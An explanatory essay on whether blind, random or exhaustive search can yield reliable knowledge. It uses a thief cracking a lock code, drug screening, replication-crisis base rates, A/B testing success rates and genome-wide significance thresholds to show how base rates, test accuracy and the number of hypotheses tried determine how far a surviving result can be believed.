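# When random search and brute force can yield reliable knowledge

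## What is undirected search, and how could it produce knowledge?

In an undirected, or blind, search, the searcher has no indication of where the answer lies. The searcher produces possible answers, tests them and keeps whatever passes. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote of trial and error-elimination, the psychologist Donald Campbell of blind variation and selective retention, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in their theory of problem solving, of "generate and test". Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* treats these as one idea. Nearly all the answers that such a search produces are wrong, and the philosophical question is whether anyone should believe the few that pass.

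### The thief and the lock

A thief who knows nothing about a lock's owner can find its four-digit code by trying every number in order, starting at 0000. At three seconds a try, all 10,000 codes would take eight hours and twenty minutes. If the code is 7294, the lock opens a little after six hours. The thief then knows the code and can write it down, sell it or use it again.

Everything the thief learned came from the lock, which stayed shut for 7,294 guesses and then opened on the next. The guesses contained no information about this lock, because the list of four-digit numbers in order is the same for every four-digit lock.

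Each code is a *candidate*, a possible answer the searcher has produced but not yet accepted. Counting is the *generator*, whatever produces the candidates. In other cases the generator may be dice, mutation, a computer listing or a person guessing. The lock is the *test*, whatever decides which candidates the searcher keeps. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all candidates the generator could produce, here the codes from 0000 to 9999. Only one code is right, so the *base rate*, the share of untested candidates that are true, is 1 in 10,000.

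The test also has a *false positive rate*, which is the share of false candidates that pass it, and a *power*, which is the share of true candidates that pass. A good lock has a false positive rate of zero and a power of 100%. A worn lock that also opens to ten of the 9,999 wrong codes has a false positive rate of about 0.1%. This doesn't matter to a thief who only wants the jewels, but a thief who wants to know the owner's code can't be sure that a code that opens the lock is the right one. A lock that sticks, and opens to the right code only half the time, has a power of 50%, so someone who tries each code once has a 50% chance of missing the right one.

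The lock is an easier case than most, because the thief knows beforehand that some code works. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, calls this kind of search elimination and contrasts it with exploration, in which the searcher does not know whether any candidate will work. James Watson was eliminating when he used molecular models to find how the four DNA bases pair up inside the double helix. On Simonton's account, one of four combinations had to fit, so each had about one chance in four before Watson tried it. A palaeontologist who digs a site without knowing whether it holds any fossils is exploring. In elimination, each failure makes the remaining candidates more likely, so after 9,999 failures on a working lock the thief knows the last code is right without dialing it. An explorer with 9,999 failures has learned only that those candidates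 don't work, and if the next one passes the test, that result is the only evidence for it.

### Random, undirected, exhaustive

"Random", "blind" and "brute force" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The thief's counting is *exhaustive*, because it tries every candidate in the space, but it isn't random, since anyone could predict the five-hundredth code. A thief who throws four ten-sided dice before each try is searching in a *uniformly random* way, with the same chance for every code on every throw. That search isn't exhaustive, because the dice can repeat some codes before others have come up. After 10,000 throws, there is still a 37% chance that the right code has never come up. On average, it takes 10,000 throws to find the code, compared with about 5,000 tries by counting.

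Counting and rolling dice are both *undirected* searches, meaning that a candidate's chance of being produced does not depend on whether it is true or useful. An undirected search does not have to be uniformly random. A thief who likes sevens and tries codes full of them first gives some codes a better chance than others, but the search is still undirected because the owner's code did not influence that preference. A thief who starts with birth years because owners often choose them has begun to direct the search, though it can still be exhaustive if the thief then tries every other code.

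The definition comes from biology. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, takes a precise version from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that a gene variant A mutates into a variant *a*, and *v* the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if *u* is greater than *v* because *a* is fitter than A. Some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light can raise the rate, but neither makes mutation directed, because neither happens on account of fitness. In the same way, the thief's fondness for sevens doesn't make the thief's search directed. Kronfeldner points out that Campbell confused the matter in 1960 with a sentence suggesting that correct trials must be no more likely than incorrect ones.

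A search can be blind without involving chance. Heylighen (1991), in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, observes that even a deterministic system can be blind if it is so complex that nobody can predict where it will settle without following it step by step. Simonton includes scans, grids and enumerations among the procedures that generate blind variations. He also concedes that his earlier work wrongly equated "blind" with "random", which Campbell never did.

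### Where an idea comes from, and whether it is true

Many people feel that a belief reached by blind trial must be a poor one, and one old view of scientific method would support them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes this view, the right method both leads an investigator to new knowledge and justifies it. On the rival view, an investigator establishes a proposition by comparing its consequences with what people observe, and its merit does not depend on how anyone came to think of it. Twentieth-century philosophers tended to assign the first view to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and the second to modern science, but historians have since found the division much less sharp.

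Hans Reichenbach's 1938 work distinguished the *context of discovery*, which is how people actually arrive at an idea, from the *context of justification*, which is how they defend it as correct. These names became standard, but his own version of the distinction was more complicated than the one that became famous. He left discovery to psychology and sociology, but he also gave philosophy the descriptive job of reconstructing scientists' thinking in a form that logic could evaluate.

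In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper separated discovery from testing more sharply. He held that how a new idea occurs to someone is a matter for psychologists and "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge", and that philosophers should study only the tests that every serious idea has to face. If he is right, a hypothesis chosen by rolling dice must face the same tests as one that came from a lifetime's study, and undirected search needs no special justification.

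A candidate's origin is irrelevant only when the test is perfect. The worn lock opens to ten wrong codes as well as the right one. If the thief copies a code from a slip of paper in the owner's desk and it opens the lock, it is very probably the owner's code. One that the thief finds after hours of trying codes in order is much more doubtful, even though the lock opens in the same way. The origin matters because it changes the base rate, and the base rate matters more when the test is less reliable.

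Popper also had a positive account of how knowledge grows, which he set out in the 1960s as conjectures and refutations. Scientists propose bold guesses rather than deriving theories from observation, and experiments eliminate the guesses that fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that Popper took a theory's long survival as only tentative corroboration. His scientist is therefore worse off than the thief, who knows when the lock opens that one code is right and all the others are wrong. When a theory passes an experiment, the scientist learns only that it has not failed yet, and has no complete list of its rivals.

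### Campbell's scheme

Campbell made the largest claim for the process. In a *Psychological Review* article of 1960 he argued that blind variation and selective retention lie behind every gain in knowledge, from a bacterium's search for food to scientific thought. He did not take this from Darwin, whom the article never cites. Simonton traces the idea to the psychologist Alexander Bain, who published a version in 1855, four years before the *Origin of Species*. (Darwin bought Bain's book on a friend's recommendation and, by Simonton's account, never read it.)

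The scheme needs a source of variation, a consistent test, and a way to keep what passes. Without variation, the thief dials 0000 every time. If the lock changes its code after every try, it will still open occasionally, but the code that opened it will probably not work again. A thief who forgets the failed codes does no better than the one with the dice, and a thief who forgets the successful code gets the door open but no longer knows how to open it again.

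Variation and retention also work against each other. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) illustrates this with the growth of salt crystals. If the solution is too hot, particles shake loose as fast as they settle. At absolute zero nothing moves, so no new order can form. Crystals grow at temperatures in between. Campbell put more weight on retention as he grew older, especially for science, where a theory that nobody passes on to the next generation dies out no matter how well it did in tests.

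Bickhard and Campbell also argue that selection has to come in somewhere. Without it, a process could regularly meet a requirement only by luck or because something guided it beforehand. Luck can explain a single success but hardly a regular run of them. A thief who opens forty locks, each on the first try, has inside information. They argue that guidance is itself either luck or the product of earlier selection, which is how Campbell fitted educated guesses into the scheme.

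Critics have mostly objected to the word "blind". Campbell came to see the problem and in 1974 proposed "unjustified" instead, meaning that nobody knows in advance whether a candidate is any good. Kronfeldner shows how much broader this term is. On a scale of how strongly the production of candidates depends on the qualities that the test rewards, only zero counts as undirected, while anything short of 100% counts as unjustified. The thief who starts with birth years is therefore blind in Campbell's later sense but not in the biologist's.

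Working scientists are plainly not at zero. Kronfeldner's example is August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped both to produce the hypothesis and to judge it, so the guess and the test were not independent. Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, finds the same link between individuals and their communities, because the background knowledge that lets one scientist form an idea also helps colleagues understand and accept it. Retreating to "unjustified" rescues Campbell's claim but, in Kronfeldner's view, makes it trivial, since few people ever thought that scientists know their guesses are right before checking them. Even Cziko's sympathetic *Without Miracles* (1995) acknowledges that one way of stating the theory may make it true by definition.

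The critics seem to be right about how scientists think. But Kekulé's example bears only on whether scientists guess blindly, not on whether blind guessing can lead to knowledge. The lock example already shows that it can, in one small and convenient case.

### Edison's haystack

The best-known historical case is Thomas Edison, who tried material after material to find ones that would work in his inventions. Nikola Tesla, who came to America in 1884 to work with Edison, was scathing about this method in 1931 remarks to the press, reproduced in Tesla Universe's *Tesla Says Edison Was an Empiricist*. Tesla said that if Edison had to find a needle in a haystack, he would examine "straw after straw" without stopping to think where the needle was likely to be. According to Tesla, a little theory and calculation would have saved Edison 90% of the work.

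Tesla called Edison's experiments "often performed at random", but the method he described is closer to the thief's counting. Edison would take a few known elements, tabulate their combinations and go through the whole list until he got a clue. Tesla's complaint was entirely about wasted effort. If his figure is right, Edison did ten times as much work as he needed to. That does not imply that his results were any less reliable, because a filament that glows for long enough in a test lamp has passed the same test however it was chosen.

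Historians who have gone through Edison's notebooks dispute even the charge of waste. Edison and his co-workers tried hundreds of substances for the carbon telephone transmitter before settling on lampblack. Michael Gorman and Bernard Carlson point out that they could not have predicted from any chemical theory of the time which form of carbon had the right electrical properties. For electric light, Edison did start from theory. He calculated from Ohm's and Joule's laws that an economical system needed a lamp of high resistance, around 100 ohms. He could not calculate from them which material would survive being heated until it glowed, so he began testing materials. Simonton notes that a filament had to meet several specifications at once and that candidates often failed some of them, such as durability. The historian Thomas Hughes called the method "hunt and try" and concluded that Edison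 used it systematically, and only where he had no theory.

The notebooks are better evidence than a recollection more than forty years later. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. Tesla worked with Edison on motors and generators, where calculation was probably more useful than it was for filaments. In the lamp work, Edison used theory to narrow the candidates, then tested those that remained one by one. Combining theory and trial in this way is common, but it carries a risk that full enumeration does not. Rules of thumb make a search faster, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they do not guarantee a solution, and a mistaken theory can direct the searcher to the wrong candidates.

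### What the search depends on

A blind search can yield knowledge only if its generator can produce a true candidate. A thief who tries only four-digit codes will never open a five-digit lock, and an inventor who tests only carbons will never find a metal that works better. Repeated failures may not reveal that the search is limited to the wrong candidates.

The test then has to tell true candidates from false ones, and the more false ones there are, the more accurate it must be. On the worn lock, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that ten wrong codes open the door, as well as the right one.

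Undirected search also needs enough trials and the time to make them. As Heintz recounts, Campbell knew that blind search requires an enormous number of trials, and he proposed accepting the first candidate that meets a set criterion. This lets the thief stop at 7294, but it does little to offset the size of the space. At three seconds a try, trying every four-digit code takes a night, while trying every twelve-digit code would take about 95,000 years.

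## If most candidates are false, when can a survivor be believed?

If a worn lock opens to ten wrong codes as well as the right one, a thief who tries codes at random and stops at the first that works has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of having found the owner's code.

People are bad at this kind of problem. *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy* (Bird, 2021) describes a 1978 experiment in which sixty Harvard medical students estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, after a positive result on a test that is 95% accurate. Almost half said 95%, and only eleven gave the right answer, just under 2%. The mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, is to judge a result by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare the condition is.

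### One pass

Suppose a chemist takes 1,000 compounds at random from a storeroom and tests whether each one kills a certain bacterium. Ten of them actually do, so the base rate is 1%. The test has a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, so on average it passes 8 of the 10 compounds that work and 49.5 of the 990 that don't. Only about 14% of the survivors kill the bacterium.

That 14% is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV, the share of candidates passing the test that are true. If *b* is the base rate, *w* the power and *f* the false positive rate, then true survivors make up *bw* of all the candidates and false survivors make up (1 − *b*)*f*, so:

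PPV = *bw* / (*bw* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For the chemist this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 0.139.

Odds make the same calculation easier to repeat. The odds of a candidate are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, which for an untested compound is 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a candidate is true once it has passed:

P(true | pass) = P(pass | true) × P(true) / P(pass)

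The probability that it is false has the same form, with "false" in place of "true". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(pass) and leaves the odds form of the theorem:

odds after a pass = (power / false positive rate) × odds before

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. The chemist's is 80/5, or 16, so a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of 14%, as before. The pass is good evidence, but the odds started so low that the compound is still probably useless. A single pass makes a candidate more likely true than false only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the initial odds against it, here 99.

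True compounds fail the test 20% of the time and false ones fail it 95% of the time, so one failure divides the odds that a compound is true by nearly five.

### Three passes

The chemist can test the survivors again, and then test whatever survives that. The average results are:

| Passes | True compounds left | False compounds left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
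| 2 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.12 | 98% |

Each test a compound passes multiplies its odds of being good by 16, so the odds are 16 to 99 after one pass, 256 to 99 after two, and 4,096 to 99 after three. By then, nearly half of the good compounds have failed at least one test. That loss is acceptable to a chemist who wants one new antibiotic, but not to one who needs a complete list.

Multiplying by 16 every time is valid only if the tests are independent, in the sense that a false compound that passed the first test is no more likely than any other false compound to pass the second, and likewise for true compounds. If the chemist reads the same dish twice, the second pass adds no information and the share of survivors that are true stays at 14%. If some useless compounds have a tint that misleads the instrument, half of the false survivors might pass again. The second likelihood ratio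 would then be 80/50, or 1.6, and only 21% of the compounds that passed twice would be true.

The chemist also has to count failures. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, derived the PPV for a claim that succeeds in at least a given number of studies, assuming the studies are identical, independent and all reported. By their formula, a compound that passes at least three tests out of ten has about a 47% chance of being true, compared with 98% for three out of three. If it passes exactly three of the ten, its chance falls below 0.1%, because a true compound would usually pass about eight. If only those three successes were reported, the compound would appear to have a 98% chance of being true.

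### Counting evidence in bits

A *bit* of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. Each pass on the chemist's test multiplies the odds by 16, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so it provides four bits. We can add bits instead of multiplying likelihood ratios, which makes it easy to see how much more evidence a candidate needs. An untested compound, with odds of 1 to 99, is 6.6 bits short of even odds. After one pass it is 2.6 bits short, after two it is 1.4 bits past even, and after three it is 5.4 bits past.

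Suppose that exactly one of 100 million equally likely alternatives is right. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the alternatives in half gives one bit of information. Twenty-seven such answers can single out one of 134 million alternatives, so singling out one of 100 million takes about 26.6 bits. A candidate that passes the chemist's test seven times gains 28 bits of evidence and has a 73% chance of being right. An eighth pass raises that chance to 98%.

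So the number of passes needed grows much more slowly than the number of false candidates. Going from a hundred alternatives to a hundred million multiplies them by a million but adds only 20 bits, or five more passes. The right answer also has to survive, however. At 80% power it has only a 17% chance of passing eight tests in a row, so a searcher who drops every candidate at its first failure will probably discard it. It is better to keep a running total for each candidate, adding four bits for each pass and subtracting 2.2 for each failure, and to drop a candidate only when its total is too low to recover.

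A stricter test can also make a survivor believable. Passing a test with a 5% false positive rate supplies at most 4.3 bits, even if the test has perfect power. Particle physicists announce a discovery only at "five sigma", which Bird equates to about one false positive in 3 million tests. At 80% power, one such pass is worth about 21 bits. The standard is this strict partly because physicists search enormous amounts of noisy data for bumps that nobody predicted. The Tevatron collider produced several bumps at three sigma that disappeared with more data. Bird concludes that a poor way of generating hypotheses needs a correspondingly strict test.

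### Are most published findings false?

Medicine and psychology mostly use a much weaker standard. A result counts as statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the arithmetic of base rates to such results. He wrote *R* for the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests, α for the false positive rate and β for the share of true relationships that a study misses:

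PPV = (1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α)

This is the chemist's formula with different symbols. At 80% power and the usual significance threshold, a finding is more likely true than false only if *R* is greater than 1 to 16.

Under the model's assumptions, each relationship either exists or doesn't, and a field's studies have similar power to detect all the real ones. Ioannidis added a term for bias, *u*. Among analyses that should not have produced a finding, *u* is the share that researchers report as findings anyway, for example because of selective reporting or flexible analysis. If *u* is 10%, the chemist's power rises from 80% to 82%, but the false positive rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 5.7, and only 5% of first-round survivors are true.

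Ioannidis's worked example is close to a blind search. A team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. With 60% power, a result that just reaches significance raises the chance that a variant's link is real from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. With 10% bias, the chance rises to only 4.4 in 10,000. He also estimated the PPV for broader kinds of research. It was about 85% for a good, large randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, 20% for well-powered exploratory epidemiology, and about 0.1% for massive searches through genes.

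Many people dispute the numbers Ioannidis put into the formula, though few dispute the formula itself. He did not measure the base rates. Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, calls them "empirically motivated" but not drawn from frequencies in real data. Autzen also ran the model on those base rates with no bias. The PPV was 94% for randomised trials, 84% for meta-analyses (which pool earlier studies) and 62% for exploratory epidemiology, all with 80% power. Only the massive searches produced mostly false findings, with a PPV of 0.4%. Ioannidis's claim that most published findings are false therefore depends on the assumed bias as well as the assumed base rates.

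Goodman and Greenland (2007) called the argument partly circular. Only the kinds of study to which Ioannidis had given a base rate of 50% or more reached a PPV of 50%. They blamed this on the bias term and on his treating all significant results alike, so that a *p*-value of 0.001 counted for no more than one of 0.05. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that even without bias the PPV was probably below 50% for most research that was neither randomised nor large. That is plausible where power is low, since at 20% power the PPV without bias for exploratory epidemiology falls from 62% to 29%.

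The critics have a point about the bias term, though. By the formula in Ioannidis's own reply, even a study with no chance errors can't raise the odds above *R*/*u*. With 10% bias, no study can multiply the odds by more than ten, or supply more than 3.3 bits of evidence, however many people take part. This limit is reasonable if bias works the same way at every level of evidence, but researchers probably can't massage their data to get a *p*-value of one in a billion as easily as one in twenty.

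### Later estimates

Another approach avoids guessing the base rate. The blog Replication Index starts from the share of all tests in a field, published or not, that reach significance. If every hypothesis were false, that share would be 5%, so any excess must come from true hypotheses. The proportion of false findings is largest if tests of true hypotheses always reach significance, because then the fewest true hypotheses, and so the most false ones, account for the total. Even then, more than half of a field's significant findings can be false only if fewer than 9.5% of its tests reach significance. The blog estimated that 23% of tests do so in social psychology and 38% in cognitive psychology, which would limit false findings to 17.6% and 8.6% of the significant ones. These limits rely on a statistical model to estimate how many failed tests went unpublished.

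In finance, Harvey, Liu and Zhu concluded that most claimed findings were probably false. They counted 158 of 296 findings as false because these missed a stricter threshold, but a finding can miss a threshold and still be true. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) uses their own estimates to show that only about 9% of the significant predictors of stock returns were false. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) estimates that at least 75% of published predictors are true.

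Not all the later estimates are lower. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, examined 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience and found a median power of 12% for small effects and 44% for medium ones. They concluded that more than half of the findings were probably false, though they too had to assume a range of base rates. The claim that most published findings are false is well supported for large searches through unlikely candidates at the 5% threshold, but nobody has established it for published research as a whole.

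### Good science in a difficult field

Many published results fail to reappear when other researchers repeat the experiments. Bird argues that careful scientists should expect many such failures if most of the hypotheses in their field are false, though scientists usually blame bad practice or bad incentives. His example is Prof. S, who works in a new area with little theory to guide her. One in ten of her hypotheses is true, and her tests are right 95% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false. About a third of the hypotheses that pass are therefore false. She may look careless when colleagues repeat her experiments, although she has done nothing wrong.

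Bird thinks some fields are bound to have low base rates of true hypotheses. Physicists had good reason to expect the Higgs boson, because it was the last untested part of a very successful theory. The makers of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug, had much weaker grounds for expecting it to work. The drug attacks plaques in the brain, but researchers disagreed about whether the plaques were the main cause of the disease, and removing them might not have helped even if they were. In psychology, one team tested whether people who sit outside a large box think more creatively than people who sit inside it. Bird considers it legitimate to test this idea, but not to expect it to be true. False positives can also lead researchers to propose more false hypotheses. The idea that powerful poses make people feel powerful drew on an earlier finding that smiling makes people happier, which later failed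 to replicate.

Bird also doubts that larger studies would help much if all they do is raise power. At Prof. S's base rate, going from 50% to 100% power raises the PPV only from 53% to 69%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.6% would then raise it to 95%. Bird acknowledges that extra power helps more when studies start out very weak. Going from 20% to 80% power roughly doubles the PPV, from 31% to 64%.

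Ulrich and Miller support Bird in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (2020). They modeled several kinds of bad practice and found that the base rate mattered most. Autzen is less convinced, because biomedical hypotheses differ so much that a single low base rate explains little. Some have years of evidence behind them, and others come from a computer search of a database. An average would have to weight each kind by how often it appears in the literature, which Bird did not do. Autzen also thinks that selective reporting plays an important part. The two explanations are compatible, and Bird says that the base rate is only one cause. A low base rate makes a hypothesis less likely to be true before it is tested, while selective reporting makes the test less reliable.

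Autzen's objection raises the more general problem of deciding which group a candidate belongs to. In his example, a gay man in London tests positive for HIV on a test with a 10% false positive rate. His chance of having the virus is about 2% given the base rate for all British men, but 60% given the rate for gay and bisexual men in London. A scientist's hunch belongs to no obvious group, but a candidate from a blind search usually belongs to the group of everything the generator produces. The base rate for that group may still be unknown.

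Some philosophers deny that ignoring base rates is a fault in classical statistics. In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier (2025) defends Deborah Mayo against Colin Howson's version of the charge and finds that Peter Achinstein's more refined version rests on largely undefended assumptions about what we care about when we evaluate a hypothesis. But someone who has run a blind search usually cares how many of the survivors are true, and the false positive rate alone cannot determine that number.

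### Working backwards from replications

If the base rate affects how many findings replicate, the replication rate should provide some information about the base rate. The Open Science Collaboration repeated one hundred psychology studies from 2008. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi and Altoe, 2026) reports that 97% of the originals had been significant but only 36% of the replications were. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (Almudevar and Almudevar, 2026) criticises the project's benchmark of 89 successes out of 97 because it assumes that every original finding was true.

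Several papers have estimated the base rate from this result. *The quest for an optimal alpha* puts it at about 10% for a broad area of experimental psychology. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* suggests 5% to 20%. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) finds that 10% fits the 36% figure, but that other combinations of base rate and power fit equally well, so the match does not confirm the estimate.

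The largest recent project found a higher replication rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. It found that 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard, which is a significant result in the same direction as the original. Rates ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen standards.

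Almudevar and Almudevar give a formula for turning such a rate into a PPV:

PPV ≈ (replication rate − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

Here the power and false positive rate are those of the replications. If these are 90% and 5%, the 49% figure implies that about 52% of the original findings were true. The base rate, calculated from the odds form, also depends on the power of the original studies. It is about 6% if they had 80% power, 10% if they had 50%, and 21% if they had 20%.

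Even these figures may be too low, because a true finding can fail to replicate. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size, but the typical effect turned out to be less than half that size, so their power to detect the real effects was lower. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that an experimental economics finding with a *p*-value of exactly 0.05 has only a one-in-four chance of replicating in a study of the same size, but just a 16% chance of having a true effect close to zero. A successful replication lowers that 16% to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%, since a small but real effect would probably have failed too. For social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, they put the chance of a near-zero effect at 76% before any replication. That estimate comes from only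 21 studies, but it suggests that "most findings are false" could be badly wrong in one field and about right in another.

Clinical trials have a much higher base rate. Almudevar and Almudevar cite research showing that new treatments have beaten standard ones about 50% to 60% of the time. One reason the figure is near half is ethical, since doctors should not assign patients to a treatment they already believe is worse.

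### What happens to experts' ideas online

Online companies have some of the best data on base rates. In an A/B test, a company shows some users the current version of a page and others a changed version, chosen at random, and compares how the two groups behave. Because the company can keep a record of every test, including the failures, it can work out the base rate from the share that pass:

base rate = (share that pass − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

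For the chemist, 5.75% of compounds passed the first test, and the formula gives the correct base rate of 1%. The formula doesn't work on journal results, because journals leave out too many failures. In a sample of papers from the 2026 replication project, about 90% of the outcomes were significant, which at 80% power would imply a base rate of 113%.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published success rates, the share of tested ideas that a company believes were real improvements. It then calculates the false positive risk, which is the share of apparent successes that would be false, or 1 minus the PPV. It uses a false positive rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, because half of the chance results look like harm and companies count only improvements as successes.

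| Source of the success rate | Success rate | False share of successes at 80% power | At 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

At a 10% success rate, more than one in five apparent successes is false, though many people would assume one in twenty from a 5% threshold. Kohavi and colleagues caution that companies count successes differently and that nobody knows the true rates.

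They also discuss a test that a website advertised as having raised conversions by 337%. Three of 82 visitors responded to the old page and 12 of 75 to the new one, giving a *p*-value of 0.009. The test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a more realistic improvement of 10%. Even at Microsoft's success rate, a significant result from such a weak test would be false 63% of the time.

Kohavi (2024), in *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*, puts the median success rate for these ideas at 10% and notes that practically every one had first been ranked and had scored well enough for someone to build it. Experienced people were usually wrong about what they thought were their best ideas. Their judgement may still have been valuable, because random changes to a page might do far worse. A base rate of 10% instead of the chemist's 1% is worth 3.5 bits, slightly less than one pass on the chemist's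 test.

Airbnb's search team, which had the lowest success rate in the table, tightened its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. If power stays at 80%, this cuts the share of its successes that are false from 26% to about 7%, but maintaining that power requires about 50% more users per test.

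## Does it matter how many hypotheses were tried first?

An investment adviser who knows nothing about the stock market can still send somebody ten correct forecasts in a row. The adviser emails 1,024 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. A month later, the adviser drops the 512 people who got the wrong forecast and sends the rest a new one, split the same way. After ten months and 2,046 emails, one person has received only correct forecasts. The version in John Allen Paulos's book *Innumeracy*, which van Maanen retells in *Letters from a clairvoyant*, starts with 32,000 letters, enough to leave 1,000 people with five correct forecasts each.

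The last client has some evidence that the adviser can foresee the market. An adviser who was guessing would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of sending that client ten correct forecasts, so the run provides ten bits of evidence. But if only one in a million people who send stock tips can foresee the market, ten correct forecasts raise the probability that this adviser can to just 0.1%. A journalist who asks the adviser for a satisfied client gets no evidence, because the scheme always produces one. The two cases differ because the client was on the list before any forecast came true, while the adviser chooses the journalist's witness afterwards.

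The number of candidates tried doesn't always matter. If the chemist tests a million compounds instead of 1,000, and 1% of them work, 14% of those that pass one test will work, as before. The number matters when the searcher shows only the best result, as the adviser does. It also matters when adding candidates doesn't add correct ones, because the base rate then falls as the list grows. For example, a twelve-digit lock has a hundred million times as many possible codes as a four-digit lock, but still has only one correct code.

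### The best of many worthless candidates

Many tests give a score instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose that worthless candidates score zero on average, that luck spreads their scores around zero in a bell curve, and that we measure scores in standard deviations. The chance that one of them scores above *x* falls roughly as e^(−*x*²/2). Among *N* worthless candidates, we should therefore expect about *N* × e^(−*x*²/2) to score above *x*. This number is one when:

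*x* = √(2 ln *N*)

The estimate is a little too high, because the bell curve's tail is thinner than e^(−*x*²/2). Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use √(2 ln *N*) as an upper limit on the average best score and give a closer approximation:

average best score ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(e*N*))

Here γ is about 0.577, and Z⁻¹(*p*) is the score that a share *p* of worthless candidates fall below.

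| Worthless candidates | Average best score | Upper limit, √(2 ln *N*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 6.4 |

A single candidate needs a score of 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. The best of 100 worthless candidates has a 92% chance of exceeding that. But the best score grows very slowly after the first few hundred candidates, so a candidate that scored ten would stand out even among a billion worthless ones.

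### Raising the bar

A searcher who tries many candidates can compensate by making the test stricter. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap between them more than once. Mathematicians call this the *union bound*. If the test has a false positive rate of *f*, the chance that at least one of *N* false candidates passes is therefore at most *Nf*. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the searcher sets *f* at 0.05/*N*, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction.

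With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Testing each at 0.05/20, or 0.25%, lowers that chance to just under 5%. This correction also works when the tests are not independent, though it is then stricter than necessary.

Geneticists correct for the number of hypotheses on a large scale. In a genome-wide association study, they test variants all along the genome for a link with a disease or trait, and nearly all the variants have none. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits the usual significance threshold to Risch and Merikangas, who divided 0.05 by a million independent tests to get 0.00000005, or 5 in 100 million.

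The genome has many more than a million variants, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so testing two neighbours is partly the same test done twice. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* derives the figure of a million from an international consortium's estimate that, in people of European descent, testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to 150 independent tests. The genome contains about 6,000 such stretches, which makes about 900,000 independent tests.

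The right threshold depends on the population or species and on how many traits geneticists study. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* reduces 7.5 million variants to 431,896 independent tests, which gives a threshold of 12 in 100 million. *Towards a Standard Threshold for Genome Wide Significance in Dogs* (Pettersson, Tengvall and Meadows, 2026) finds that 42 to 50 in 100 million is strict enough. A study of many traits needs a stricter threshold, because each trait multiplies the number of tests. *Genome-wide haplotype association study in imaging genetics using whole-brain sulcal openings* covers 123 traits, so it divides 0.05 by 123 million.

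To keep 80% power, a study that tests a million hypotheses needs only about five times as many people as a study that tests one. The genome-wide threshold is about 5.5 standard deviations from zero, compared with 1.96 for a single test. In Ioannidis's schizophrenia example, an association that passes the 5% threshold has odds of about 12 to 10,000 of being real. If the study is large enough to keep the same power, an association that passes the genome-wide threshold has odds of 1,200 to 1.

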